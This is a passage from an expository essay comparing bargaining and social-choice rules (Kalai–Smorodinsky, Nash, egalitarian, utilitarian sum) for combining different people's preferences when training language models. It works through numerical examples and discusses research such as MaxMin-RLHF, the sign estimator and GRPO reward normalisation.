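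The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last feasible point on the ray from the disagreement point to the ideal point. In the running example with four responses, the ray goes from (0, 0) towards (10, 4), so party 2 gets 0.4 units for each unit that party 1 gets. The Nash solution C lies above the ray because it gives party 2 a larger fraction of its possible gain than party 1. Mixing in some of response A raises party 1's utility and lowers party 2's. The ray meets the line between C and A at about (6.52, 2.61), a lottery with an 87% chance of C and a 13% chance of A, where each party gets 65% of its largest possible gain. If we multiply party 2's utilities by 10, the ideal point moves to (10, 40) and the solution moves to (6.52, 26.1), which is the same lottery.

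The running example also shows why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Dividing party 1's utilities by 10 and party 2's by 4 moves the ideal point to (1, 1), A to (1, 0), B to (0, 1), and the point on the ray to about (0.65, 0.65). The smaller feasible set with corners R, A, B and that point is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality give each party 0.65 in it. The full feasible set contains the smaller one and has the same ideal point, so by individual monotonicity each party must get at least 0.65 there too. The point on the ray is the only feasible point that gives both parties that much.

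The rule violates independence. If A becomes unavailable, the ideal point becomes (6, 4) and the solution moves to (4.8, 3.2), a lottery of 80% C and 20% B, whereas the Nash solution stays at C. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves because party 1 no longer gives up A. Chen and Hooker (2020) note in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that people sometimes describe the rule as minimising each player's relative concession. But the outcome under this rule depends on each party's best policy, so errors in estimating those policies affect everyone.

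Kapeller and Steinerberger offer a different argument for the rule. They imagine a divorcing couple who will divide their property by a bargaining solution but can first ask a court to randomly assign a single item, such as a vase, to one of them. Each ruling moves the disagreement point a short distance in a random direction. They work out an allocation that gives neither side a reason to go to court, and report that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always seems to be at least as good for both sides as this allocation.

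In their worked example, going to court would still benefit the second player on average under either rule. For a shift of 0.01, the expected benefit is about 0.0017 under the Nash solution and 300 times smaller under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The example exaggerates the contrast, because its disagreement point is exactly where the Nash solution reaches a corner of the feasible set. If the disagreement point were a little to either side, small random shifts would not change the Nash payoffs on average.

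### When everyone's best outcome improves

Individual monotonicity does not guarantee that every user of an upgraded model will be at least as well off as before. Suppose an upgrade makes response A worth (20, 0) instead of (10, 0) and leaves the other responses unchanged. The ideal point becomes (20, 4), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (10.3, 2.07). Party 2's utility falls from 2.61 to 2.07, although no response has become worse for it. Under the Nash solution, it falls from 3 to 2.14.

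The condition does not apply here because party 1's best outcome has changed. A more capable model will often raise several parties' best outcomes at once, and some parties may then lose under the rule. The condition also assumes that the disagreement point stays fixed, but a new model usually comes with a new reference policy.

The same limit appears when people divide goods. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) studies fair division among people with equal rights to a common stock. When two people share one good, increasing the stock leaves neither worse off under the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but with two or more goods, an increase can leave someone worse off under either solution. The egalitarian solution never leaves anyone worse off when the feasible set grows, but it is not scale invariant.

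### Three or more parties

Suppose a model serves three parties and can give two responses besides the reference: X, worth (1, 0, 1), and Y, worth (0, 1, 1). Parties 1 and 2 want different responses, and party 3 is happy with either. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1). A coin toss between X and Y is worth (0.5, 0.5, 1), which seems a sensible compromise.

Requiring equal fractions does much worse, because nobody gains anything. Under any lottery over X, Y and the reference policy, party 3 gets the sum of what parties 1 and 2 get, so the three amounts can be equal only if all of them are zero. The rule therefore selects the reference policy. Roth used this example to show that the rule is not Pareto optimal with three or more parties.

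The result is less extreme if the feasible set is comprehensive, meaning that the model can also waste utility, for instance by giving party 3 a worse answer than it could. The rule then gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the coin toss is still better for party 3 and no worse for the others.

Roth also proved that no other rule avoids the difficulty. Suppose the model can now give a third response, Z, worth (1, 1, 0). The three parties are then in symmetric positions, so a rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality must give each of them ⅔. Before Z was available, every Pareto optimal policy gave party 3 a utility of 1. Party 3 therefore loses a third of its utility, even though the feasible set has grown and every party's best outcome is still 1. This violates individual monotonicity, so no rule can satisfy symmetry, Pareto optimality and individual monotonicity together.

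*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) shows that dropping symmetry does not help. With the three responses, no policy gives the parties more than 2 in total, so at least one party gets less than 1. Without the response that gives this party nothing, every Pareto optimal policy would give it 1.

This counts against individual monotonicity as much as against any rule. Party 3 used to get everything it wanted only because no response suited both parties 1 and 2. Once one does, party 3 has no obvious claim to more than the others.

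Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) keeps Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance but weakens the monotonicity condition. Its solution applies leximin to the fractions, making the smallest as large as possible, then the second smallest among the policies that tie, and so on. With only X and Y available, the smallest fraction cannot exceed 0.5, and the best policy that reaches 0.5 is the coin toss worth (0.5, 0.5, 1).

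Imai proved that this is the only solution with five properties, the three he kept and two new ones. The first new property is a limited form of Nash's independence. It requires that removing options leave the solution unchanged if the solution is still available and the ideal point has not moved. The second is a narrower form of individual monotonicity, which protects a party only when enlarging the feasible set leaves the other parties with the same possible combinations of utilities, not just the same best outcomes. Before Z was added, parties 1 and 2 could not both get more than 0.5, but now both can get 1. The narrower condition therefore does not protect party 3, and leximin lowers its utility from 1 to ⅔. With only two parties, the narrower condition amounts to the original one because each party faces only one other.

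The economist Driesen, who extended Imai's solution to parties with unequal weights, emphasises that under leximin no party can gain by destroying some of its own utility. Under the Nash solution, a party can sometimes gain this way. In the example at the start of this section, party 2 would have got 0.75 instead of 0.7 if it had found the new response worthless.

Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, found that individual monotonicity is a much stronger condition when it applies to all feasible points, including those that leave someone below the disagreement point. A developer who appeals to monotonicity should therefore specify whether it covers those points.

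### Relative improvement for groups

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to the related problem of choosing one statistical predictor for several groups of people. A group's utility is minus its risk, which is the predictor's average loss on that group. The disagreement point is a baseline that ignores individual information, such as predicting the average income for everyone. The ideal point gives each group the utility it would get from its own best predictor, even if that predictor would do worse than the baseline for another group.

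For each group, Han and colleagues define relative improvement as

(baseline risk − actual risk) / (baseline risk − lowest achievable risk for that group).

Relative improvement is 0 if the predictor does no better than the baseline for the group, and 1 if it does as well as a predictor fitted to that group alone. With squared error, it is the share of the explainable variation in the group's outcomes that the predictor captures. Han and colleagues choose the predictor that maximizes the lowest relative improvement across groups. They establish conditions under which bargaining theory's convexity assumption is harmless, then show that for two groups this choice is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For more groups they use Imai's leximin version, but leave open how to compute it efficiently.

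No group does worse than the baseline under this rule if the baseline is one of the available predictors. The baseline gives every group a relative improvement of 0, so the best achievable minimum cannot be negative.

Han and colleagues also show that three existing fairness criteria correspond to other bargaining rules. The first minimises the worst group's loss, which means maximising the lowest utility without reference to a disagreement point. The second maximises the smallest reduction in risk from the baseline, also called explained variance, and corresponds to the egalitarian solution. The third minimises the largest regret, where a group's regret is how far it falls short of its own best result. This corresponds to the equal-loss solution, which measures each party's loss from the ideal point.

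The table applies the four criteria to the running example. Each pair of percentages shows what share of its largest possible gain each party receives, with party 1 listed first.

| Criterion | Bargaining rule | Shares in the running example | Shares if party 2's utilities are multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss | Highest minimum utility | 34%, 86% | 88%, 22% |
| Explained variance | Egalitarian | 34%, 86% | 88%, 22% |
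| Regret | Equal loss | 77%, 43% | 38%, 84% |
| Relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 65%, 65% | 65%, 65% |

The first two rows agree because the reference policy is worth 0 to both parties. Equal gains favour the party with less to gain, since the same number of units is a larger share of its maximum, and equal losses favour the other party for the same reason. Multiplying party 2's utilities by 10 changes which party has less to gain, so it reverses both results.

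Han and colleagues used the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US census survey, to find out how often groups differ in this way. They predicted the logarithm of income for full-time employees in each of the 50 states from one of four features: age, education, marital status, or whether the person was the household's reference person. They divided the employees into two groups, either by sex or by race (white and non-white). Combining the states, features and groupings gave 400 configurations. For each configuration, they traced the Pareto frontier by fitting linear models with 10,001 different weightings of the two groups.

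They compared two groups' potential gains with the gap ratio, which divides one group's largest possible improvement over the baseline by the other's. It ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. Only 27% of the configurations were nearly symmetric, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and in 26% one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. The differences were largest when the feature was household status and the groups were divided by race. In that case 86% of states had a ratio below 0.5 or above 2, and none was nearly symmetric.

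In North Dakota, age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for those of white workers. Minimising the largest regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gave both groups 57%.

The figure is negative because white workers have much less to gain. If non-white workers can gain 1 unit, white workers can gain about 0.1. At 82%, non-white workers are 0.18 units short of their best result, and at −74%, white workers are 0.174 units short of theirs. The two regrets are almost equal, as they should be under this criterion, but a shortfall of that size is more than white workers could gain in total. The effect was milder in Hawaii, where age is about 3.5 times as useful for white workers as for non-white workers.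 Minimising regret there gave white workers 78% and non-white workers 24%.

The differences shrink when the model uses all four features together, but they do not always disappear. In California, the gap ratios with all four features were close to even, at 1.22 by sex and 1.14 by race. In North Dakota, they were still 0.53 and 0.32.

Relative improvement equalises the two percentages by construction, so the equal percentages in North Dakota are not evidence that it is the better criterion. The useful finding is that groups often differ in how much they can gain, so the choice of criterion matters in practice. This evidence comes from linear predictors of income, not language models with learned utilities. It also gives little reason to prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky to Nash, because the Nash solution is scale invariant too and never leaves a party below the disagreement point. Han and colleagues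 base that preference on individual monotonicity, which they say guarantees that richer classes of models benefit every group. But by their definition, the guarantee applies only if the other groups' best results stay the same, and a richer class will often improve those too.

There is also a case for the unequal outcome in North Dakota. In the units used above, moving from −74% and 82% to 57% and 57% means white workers gain about 0.13 and non-white workers lose 0.25. Someone who thinks a unit of prediction error matters equally in both groups could consider this a bad trade. Han and colleagues do not claim that relative improvement is always best. They recommend that practitioners first decide which axioms matter in their setting, and they regard scale invariance as essential when groups differ greatly in how predictable they are.

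### The party that is hard to please

Chen and Hooker object that one party whose gains are very hard to achieve can limit everyone else's gains. In their extreme case, one party can gain only if all the others stay at the default. Equal fractions then require everyone to stay at the default, so every possible improvement is lost because one party cannot gain alongside the others.

This can happen if the policy must always give the same answer. Suppose answer G gives nine parties everything they want and the tenth nothing, while answer H does the reverse. Neither gives all ten parties a gain, so the rule selects the reference policy.

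If the model can randomise, all ten can gain. A coin toss between G and H gives each half of its maximum. More generally, suppose one policy helps the hard-to-please party without leaving anyone else below the disagreement point, and another helps all the others. A lottery that usually picks the first and occasionally the second benefits everyone, even if the second is bad for the hard-to-please party. Chen and Hooker's extreme case therefore cannot arise when lotteries are available.

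Lotteries also let a developer give each of n parties at least 1/n of its largest gain on average. The developer can follow each party's best acceptable policy with probability 1/n, and no party falls below the disagreement point under another party's policy. Maximising the smallest fraction therefore also gives every party at least 1/n of its largest gain. But a developer who insists on exactly equal fractions may still end up with the reference policy, as Roth's example with X and Y shows, even though a coin toss would benefit everyone. Lotteries rule out this outcome only if the developer maximises the smallest fraction or uses leximin.

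A weaker version of the objection still holds. With G and H, leximin gives all ten parties 50%. The Nash solution chooses G 90% of the time, which gives nine of the parties 90% each and the tenth 10%. Maximising the sum gives the nine 100% and the tenth nothing. Under leximin, one dissenter halves what each of the other nine gets, and adding more parties that agree with the nine would not change this.

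Ignoring the number of parties on each side also protects small parties from changes in how the developer draws the groups. If the nine parties are really one group that the developer has divided into nine identical parts, the division moves the Nash solution from an even split to 90% and 10% but doesn't change the leximin result. Weights of the kind Driesen introduced could give the larger side more. Chen and Hooker add that the rule apparently lacks a parameter like the one some other rules use to adjust the balance between fairness and total utility.

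The complaint about parties whose gains require large losses from others can also be about units. Suppose party 1 can gain up to 100 and party 2 up to 1, and the frontier is the straight line between (100, 0) and (0, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (50, 0.5), so party 1 gives up 50 units to provide party 2 with half a unit. The Nash solution is the same. Calling this a waste assumes that a unit means the same thing for both parties, which neither rule assumes.

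## The case for comparing people's utilities: equal gains, or the largest sum

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat a party's utilities as numbers without a meaningful unit. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts them with rules that need the numbers to measure something concrete, such as the amount a person would pay for an outcome. The egalitarian solution and the sum of utilities are both such rules. If a unit means the same thing for everyone, a developer can compare one party's gain with another's loss. People who accept such comparisons still disagree about how to use them. The egalitarian solution equalises the parties' gains, while maximising the sum ignores who receives them.

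### Equal gains

In the running example, the reference response R is worth (0, 0), A is worth (10, 0), B (0, 4) and C (6, 3). A lottery with a 57% chance of C and a 43% chance of B gives each party the same expected gain, 3.43.

Kalai derived this rule in 1977 from conditions on the agreement, as Nash had done for the product. He kept symmetry and a weaker form of Pareto optimality, which excludes a point only if some other point is better for every party. The main new condition, strong monotonicity, requires that no party lose when the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays fixed. Unlike individual monotonicity, it applies even when the other parties' best outcomes change. A developer using this rule could therefore promise that new capabilities will leave nobody worse off, as long as the default does not change.

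The running example shows why these conditions leave only one choice. The feasible set contains a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (3.43, 3.43). If the square were the whole feasible set, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality would select (3.43, 3.43). The actual set is larger, so each party must still get at least 3.43, and only one feasible point gives both parties that much.

Scale invariance cannot hold alongside these conditions. If it did, the rule would also choose the far corner of every rectangle, because a rectangle is a square in different units. The feasible set contains a rectangle whose far corner is C, so party 1 would have to get at least 6. It also contains the square with its far corner at (3.43, 3.43), so party 2 would have to get at least 3.43, but no policy achieves both minimums.

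Without scale invariance, scaling up a party's utilities can leave that party worse off under the equal-gains rule. If we multiply party 2's utilities by 10, B is worth (0, 40) and C is worth (6, 30). Gains are now equal at 8.82, under a lottery with a 71% chance of A and a 29% chance of C. Party 2's 8.82 is only 0.88 in the old units, about a quarter of what it had before. This happens because the rule matches the two numbers, and party 2 now reaches any given number with a tenth of the real benefit, leaving more for party 1. Maximizing the sum has the opposite effect, since the choice moves to B, party 2's favourite.

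Without symmetry, Kalai's approach allows a wider family of proportional solutions, which keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. In the old units, the new lottery gives party 1 ten times as much as party 2, so changing a unit has the same effect as changing the ratio. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, later extended the egalitarian rule to games in which smaller coalitions can also cooperate. They described its principle as equal compensation, measured in "interpersonally compared utilities".

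The egalitarian rule also gives the same result whether the parties bargain once or in stages. Suppose an early model can give only R, A and B. The rule then gives each party a gain of 2.86. If C becomes available and the parties count further gains from that point, they still finish at (3.43, 3.43). Under the Nash rule, the early agreement is (5, 2), and bargaining again from there leads to about (6.17, 2.88) instead of C. The egalitarian rule's consistency is an advantage for a developer who trains each version of a model from the previous one.

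### When equality wastes a gain

Suppose the only response besides R is D, worth (2, 5). Then the parties can gain equally only at R, where neither gains. If the model could also deliberately give party 2 a worse answer, the rule would choose (2, 2), which wastes three units that party 2 could have had without making party 1 worse off. Weak Pareto optimality allows this because D is better than (2, 2) only for party 2.

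Applying leximin to the gains avoids the waste. D and (2, 2) both have a lowest gain of 2, but D's other gain is higher, so leximin chooses D. In the running example, leximin makes no difference, because neither party can gain without the other losing.

The repair violates strong monotonicity. If the model gains a further response E, worth (4, 4), leximin switches from D to E and party 2 falls from 5 to 4. Every rule that guarantees full Pareto optimality has this problem. Such a rule must choose (2, 5) when D is the only response besides R, and (5, 2) when D's mirror image is the only one. If the model can give both responses, strong monotonicity requires that each party get at least 5, which is impossible. A developer who wants to promise that no upgrade will hurt anyone must therefore sometimes withhold an improvement that would help one party without hurting the other. Han and colleagues,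 who prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky in their own setting, say that someone who cares more about strong monotonicity than scale invariance should choose the egalitarian rule.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries follow expected utility, and that society's do too. It also assumes that society's preferences treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Social welfare must then be the sum of individual utilities, apart from an arbitrary choice of unit and zero. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) restate the theorem in *The Sign Estimator* and use it to justify learning a population's average utility.

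Suppose society gives every lottery a score. Two lotteries that offer each person the same expected utility must have the same score, because everyone is indifferent between them, so the score depends only on the list of expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries, the score of the mixture is the probability-weighted average of their scores, and each person's expected utility is the same kind of average. The score must therefore be a linear function of the expected utilities, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, and symmetry makes the weights equal.

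This rules out both the product of gains and the lowest gain as measures of social welfare. Both are zero at A and at B, but positive for a coin toss between them, which is worth (5, 2). Society would then prefer the toss to either of its possible results, which is inconsistent with expected utility. One reply is that the preference is reasonable because the toss gives both parties a chance. This reply is especially persuasive for a language model that answers many prompts, because choosing at random between A and B each time serves each party about half the time, whereas always choosing A never serves party 2.

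The theorem also does not set the units of utility, and the largest sum depends on them. Treating people symmetrically has a definite meaning only after someone decides how a unit for party 1 compares with a unit for party 2. Aouad and colleagues also caution that the utilities in their model describe fixed outcomes, while Harsanyi's describe lotteries.

Maximizing the sum has the practical advantage of needing no disagreement point, because adding a constant to one party's scores raises every total equally and leaves the choice unchanged. But it can also leave a party worse off than the default. If the model could give a response worth 20 to party 1 and −5 to party 2, maximizing the sum would select it, with a total of 15, and party 2 would have been better off without any preference training.

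### Learning the average from pooled choices

Aouad and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to everyone's choices need not maximise the sum of their utilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer a new answer to the default by 1 unit, while the other 30% are 4 units worse off with it. The new answer lowers average utility by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people choose it 51.7% of the time, so the pooled reward model scores it above the default. If the minority's loss were 100 units instead of 4, the rate would fall only to 51.2%, and the reward model would still score the new answer higher.

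Aouad and colleagues also derive a general formula for the case in which utilities are linear in a response's features and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities, and each person's weight depends on how variable their choices are. A choice between two equally good answers has a variance of 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for a choice that goes the same way 99% of the time. The formula implies that as someone's utilities grow, their weight shrinks at the same rate, so their influence levels off instead of disappearing. This is milder than Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that the fit ignores the people who care most.

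Their remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the standard loss, which depends on the size of the predicted score difference, with one that depends only on whether the model ranks the chosen response higher. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, most choices favour the response with the higher average utility, so a model that fits the majority in every pair ranks the responses correctly.

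Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, across 43,834 pairs, and the researchers fitted a utility function to each person's estimates. The standard method disagreed with the average of these functions on 11.6% of pairs, while the sign estimator disagreed with it on 8.2%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the sign estimator tolerates some departure from it.

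However, the sign estimator does not solve the 70%/30% example. That population is far from symmetric, and people still choose the new answer 51.7% of the time, so the sign estimator also ranks it first. Assuming symmetry excludes cases where a small group with a great deal at stake should outweigh a mildly interested majority, which are the cases where adding utilities differs most from counting votes.

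### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an egalitarian alternative for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first proved what they call an impossibility result for training on a single pooled reward. It is a lower bound on a group's alignment gap, the difference between what the group would get from a policy trained for it alone and what it gets from the pooled policy. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. The theorem rules out a pooled policy that is ideal for a distinctive minority. But no single policy can be ideal for two groups that want different things, so the theorem does not show that another compromise would be better.

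Their method first sorts people into groups with an expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting each reward model to the people assigned to it. The developer must choose the number of groups. Policy training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

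In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short reviews. These two aims hardly conflict, so the test is little evidence of how the method would work for groups whose wishes are incompatible.

A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues built three pairs of groups with different preferences. When one group in the first pair outnumbered the other by ten to one, the pooled reward model correctly predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model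 over the original. In the ten-to-one row, the first figure in each pair is for the majority.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

The minority's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under the single reward model trained on a ten-to-one split. This comparison favours MaxMin-RLHF, because Chakraborty and colleagues fitted its mixture of rewards to evenly divided groups. Against the single reward model trained on equal groups, the advantage is 0.8 to 8 points, and with 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 7 points. They also did not test a model trained on the sum of the two learned rewards, so we can't tell how much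 of the benefit comes from learning two rewards and how much from favouring the worse-off group.

Later work has found weaknesses in the grouping step. Aouad and colleagues tested grouping on their simulated population, with five choices per user. Two groups gave a better estimate of average utility than pooling did, but performance declined with three or five groups, perhaps because each reward model had less data. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that such methods generally assume the developer knows who belongs to which group. This objection applies only partly to MaxMin-RLHF, which infers the groups but still needs to know which choices came from the same person.

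### The lowest utility or the lowest gain

Chakraborty and colleagues call their rule egalitarian, but it differs from Kalai's. Their rule maximises the lowest expected reward without subtracting what each group would get from the reference policy, so it raises the lowest utility, while Kalai's egalitarian solution raises the lowest gain. Both rules have been linked to the philosopher John Rawls. The economist Saglam credits him with the egalitarian solution, whereas Han and colleagues reserve the name "Rawlsian" for maximising the lowest utility.

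The two rules agree in the running example only because R is worth 0 to both parties. Adding 5 to all of party 1's scores changes none of the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but B is now worth (5, 4) and C (11, 3). The highest possible minimum is now 4, at B, where party 1 gains nothing over the reference policy. The equal-gains rule still selects the original lottery between B and C. A group can lose under MaxMin-RLHF merely because its reward model's scores are all higher by a constant.

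In some cases it may be better to maximise the lowest utility. Suppose party 2 starts out badly off: on a scale that really is common to both parties, R and A are worth −40 to party 2, C is worth −10 and B is worth 0, while party 1's utilities are as before. Maximising the lowest utility selects B, which brings party 2 up to zero. Measured from R, party 2's possible gains are ten times those in the original example, so equalising gains produces the lottery that is 71% A. Someone who wants to help the worst-off will prefer B. But choosing on that basis requires knowing how well off each party is, as well as how much it gains, and comparisons between responses do not contain that information.

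### Where comparable units come from

The simplest way to make learned utilities comparable is to rescale each party's scores to the same range, such as 0 to 1. In the running example, party 1's scores range from 0 to 10 and party 2's from 0 to 4. Dividing by these ranges makes C worth (0.6, 0.75) and gives it the largest sum. Equalising gains after the same division gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because each party's gain is now a fraction of its maximum. Under either rule, the result depends on each party's most extreme scores.

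Keeping everyone's rewards between the same two bounds is not enough to make them comparable. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume such bounds in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, which studies a family of rules for combining learned rewards. One party's rewards could still span only a tenth of the allowed range while another's span all of it, and a sum would then give the second party far more influence.

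A developer could also give every party's scores the same variance. If the four responses are equally common, party 1's scores have a standard deviation of 4.24 and party 2's 1.79. Dividing each party's scores by their standard deviation makes one of party 2's units count as much as 2.4 of party 1's. But the standard deviations depend on how often each response appears, so a developer who samples from a different policy will get different units.

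Some training algorithms automatically normalise rewards in a similar way. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that shifting or rescaling all the rewards therefore has no effect. With many samples, the algorithm in effect maximises expected reward divided by its standard deviation under the current policy. With two samples, the result depends only on which one scored higher.

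When there are several parties, it matters whether the developer adds their scores before or after normalising them. If the developer adds the scores first and then applies GRPO, the raw units still determine each party's influence. If the developer normalises each party's scores separately and then adds them, every party has the same variance on every prompt where it scores the samples differently. With two samples per prompt, each party then effectively casts one equal vote for the sample it scores higher.

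Normalising prompt by prompt also removes differences in intensity that the Nash solution preserves. In the earlier example with two prompts, the Nash solution chose party 1's favourite answer on the prompt where that answer was worth 9 to party 1, and party 2's favourite on the prompt where party 1 had only 1 at stake. After per-prompt normalisation of two sampled answers, each party's scores are +1 and −1 on both prompts, so every choice of answers gives the same sum. Dividing all of a party's scores by the same number would have kept the ratio of 9 to 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that if GRPO subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, its reward term matches that of standard RLHF.

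Money provides a unit from outside the preference data. A developer could ask how much people would pay to get one response instead of another, then add the amounts. But a dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so the sum would favour richer parties. Equalising dollar gains would instead favour poorer parties, since the same dollar gain benefits a rich party less.

Hours saved or injuries avoided are less sensitive to wealth, but they cover only part of what people want from a language model. Even a common physical unit may not make people's utilities comparable. Han and colleagues measure every group's loss in the same units of prediction error, but say that one unit need not matter equally to each group.

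### Units are weights

The table shows the effect of each choice of units in the running example. The second column shows how many of party 1's units count as much as one of party 2's.

| Source of the units | Party 1 units per party 2 unit | Largest sum | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1 | A | 57% C, 43% B |
| Equal variance | 2.4 | C | 90% C, 10% A |
| Equal range | 2.5 | C | 87% C, 13% A |
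| Outside evidence that party 2's units are worth ten times as much | 10 | B | 71% A, 29% C |

Making the units comparable and then adding is the same as adding the raw scores with a weight of 1 for party 1 and the number in the second column for party 2. Because the feasible set is convex, every point on the frontier has the largest weighted total for some choice of weights. The slope of a straight line that touches the set at that point without cutting into it gives those weights. When party 2's weight is exactly 6, B, C and every lottery between them tie, including the lottery with equal gains.

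*MPO* (2025), a later paper on combining preferences, uses this connection to relate MaxMin-RLHF to methods that add rewards with fixed weights. The lowest of several utilities equals their smallest possible weighted average, which puts all the weight on the lowest. Maximising the lowest utility is therefore like choosing a policy against an opponent who picks the weights. In the running example, the opponent's best choice is 1/7 for party 1 and 6/7 for party 2. With those weights, B, C and the egalitarian lottery all have a weighted average of 3.43, and no policy has a higher one.

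Knowing the weights is not always enough to find the policy. With a weight of 6, the weighted sum is the same for the 57% lottery as for any other mixture of B and C. If the developer adds a small KL penalty and the reference policy gives the four responses equal probability, training leads to roughly half B and half C, with gains of 3 and 3.5. To equalise the gains, the developer would have to raise party 1's relative weight very slightly.

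The argument also needs a convex feasible set. Suppose the model must always give the same answer, and C is worth (4, 2) instead of (6, 3). For C to beat A, party 2's weight must be at least 3, and for C to beat B, it must be at most 2. No weight meets both conditions, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects C, even though C is the only one of the three that benefits both parties. Maximizing either the product of the gains or the minimum gain would select it.

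When the feasible set is convex, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so maximising one does not justify a policy. The developer has to defend the weights. The Nash solution derives them from the parties' gains, while range normalisation derives them from the most extreme scores. The weights can directly reflect differences in how much the parties have at stake only if they are based on outside evidence about those stakes.

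### Whether intensity should count

Supporters of the sum think the intensity of people's preferences matters morally. In the earlier case of tone against medical safety, they would put the endangered party first, even if it is in the minority. In a related criticism, Aouad and colleagues call it undesirable that standard reward modelling discounts strong preferences.

People who would rather ignore intensity doubt that anyone can measure it fairly. A large score gap may only mean that a party chose consistently, and parties have a reason to exaggerate. Some people would object even to perfect measurements, because they think a party should not get more say over a shared model simply by feeling more strongly. They see scale invariance as a way to protect the parties' equal standing.

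However, scale-invariant rules may still compare people's utilities. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions a standard textbook's claim that the Nash solution involves no such comparison. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives reason for doubt because it treats 65% of party 1's largest gain as equivalent to 65% of party 2's, whether those gains are trivial or life-saving. This avoids comparing units of utility but still relies on a standard for when two parties are equally well served.

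Even when utilities are compared, having more at stake may not help a party. If party 2's stakes really are ten times as large, maximizing the sum gives party 2 its favourite response, while equal gains cut its real benefit by three quarters. A defender of equal gains can say that party 2 still gains as much as party 1, and that people who benefit easily have no claim to more. This is plausible when the benefits are comforts, but much less so when party 2's large numbers stand for injuries avoided, because equal gains would then allow more injuries in order to improve party 1's answers. For such stakes, records of actual harm would support a comparison better than preference scores could, and would be a reason to give party 2 more weight or set a minimum level of safety before bargaining begins.

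## What preference data reveal about a person's scale and zero

Developers usually have little outside evidence about each party's stakes, so they often have to rely on the party's recorded choices between pairs of responses. These choices don't determine the zero or the unit of a party's utilities, and the three bargaining solutions differ in how much this affects their results.

### What a comparison identifies

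One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to assume that people perceive their own utilities with some error. In the version that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses, a person has utility u(x, y) for response y to prompt x. When choosing, the person adds a random error to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale τ, then

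P(y preferred to y′) = σ((u(x, y) − u(x, y′)) / τ),

where σ is the logistic function. The scale τ measures how noisy the person's choices are. Even with unlimited data, a reward model can only recover scores of the form

r(x, y) = u(x, y) / τ + b(x),

where b(x) can be any number, and a different one for each prompt. It cancels because annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Doubling both u and τ also leaves every choice probability unchanged.

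A policy doesn't influence which prompts users send, so the constant b(x) changes every policy's value by the same amount, the average of b(x) over users' prompts. The feasible set shifts along that party's axis but keeps its shape. This doesn't change the choice under the sum, or under any rule that measures gains from a disagreement point that shifts with the set. The noise τ, however, stretches or shrinks the set along that axis, which can change the choice under the sum and under the equal-gains rule.

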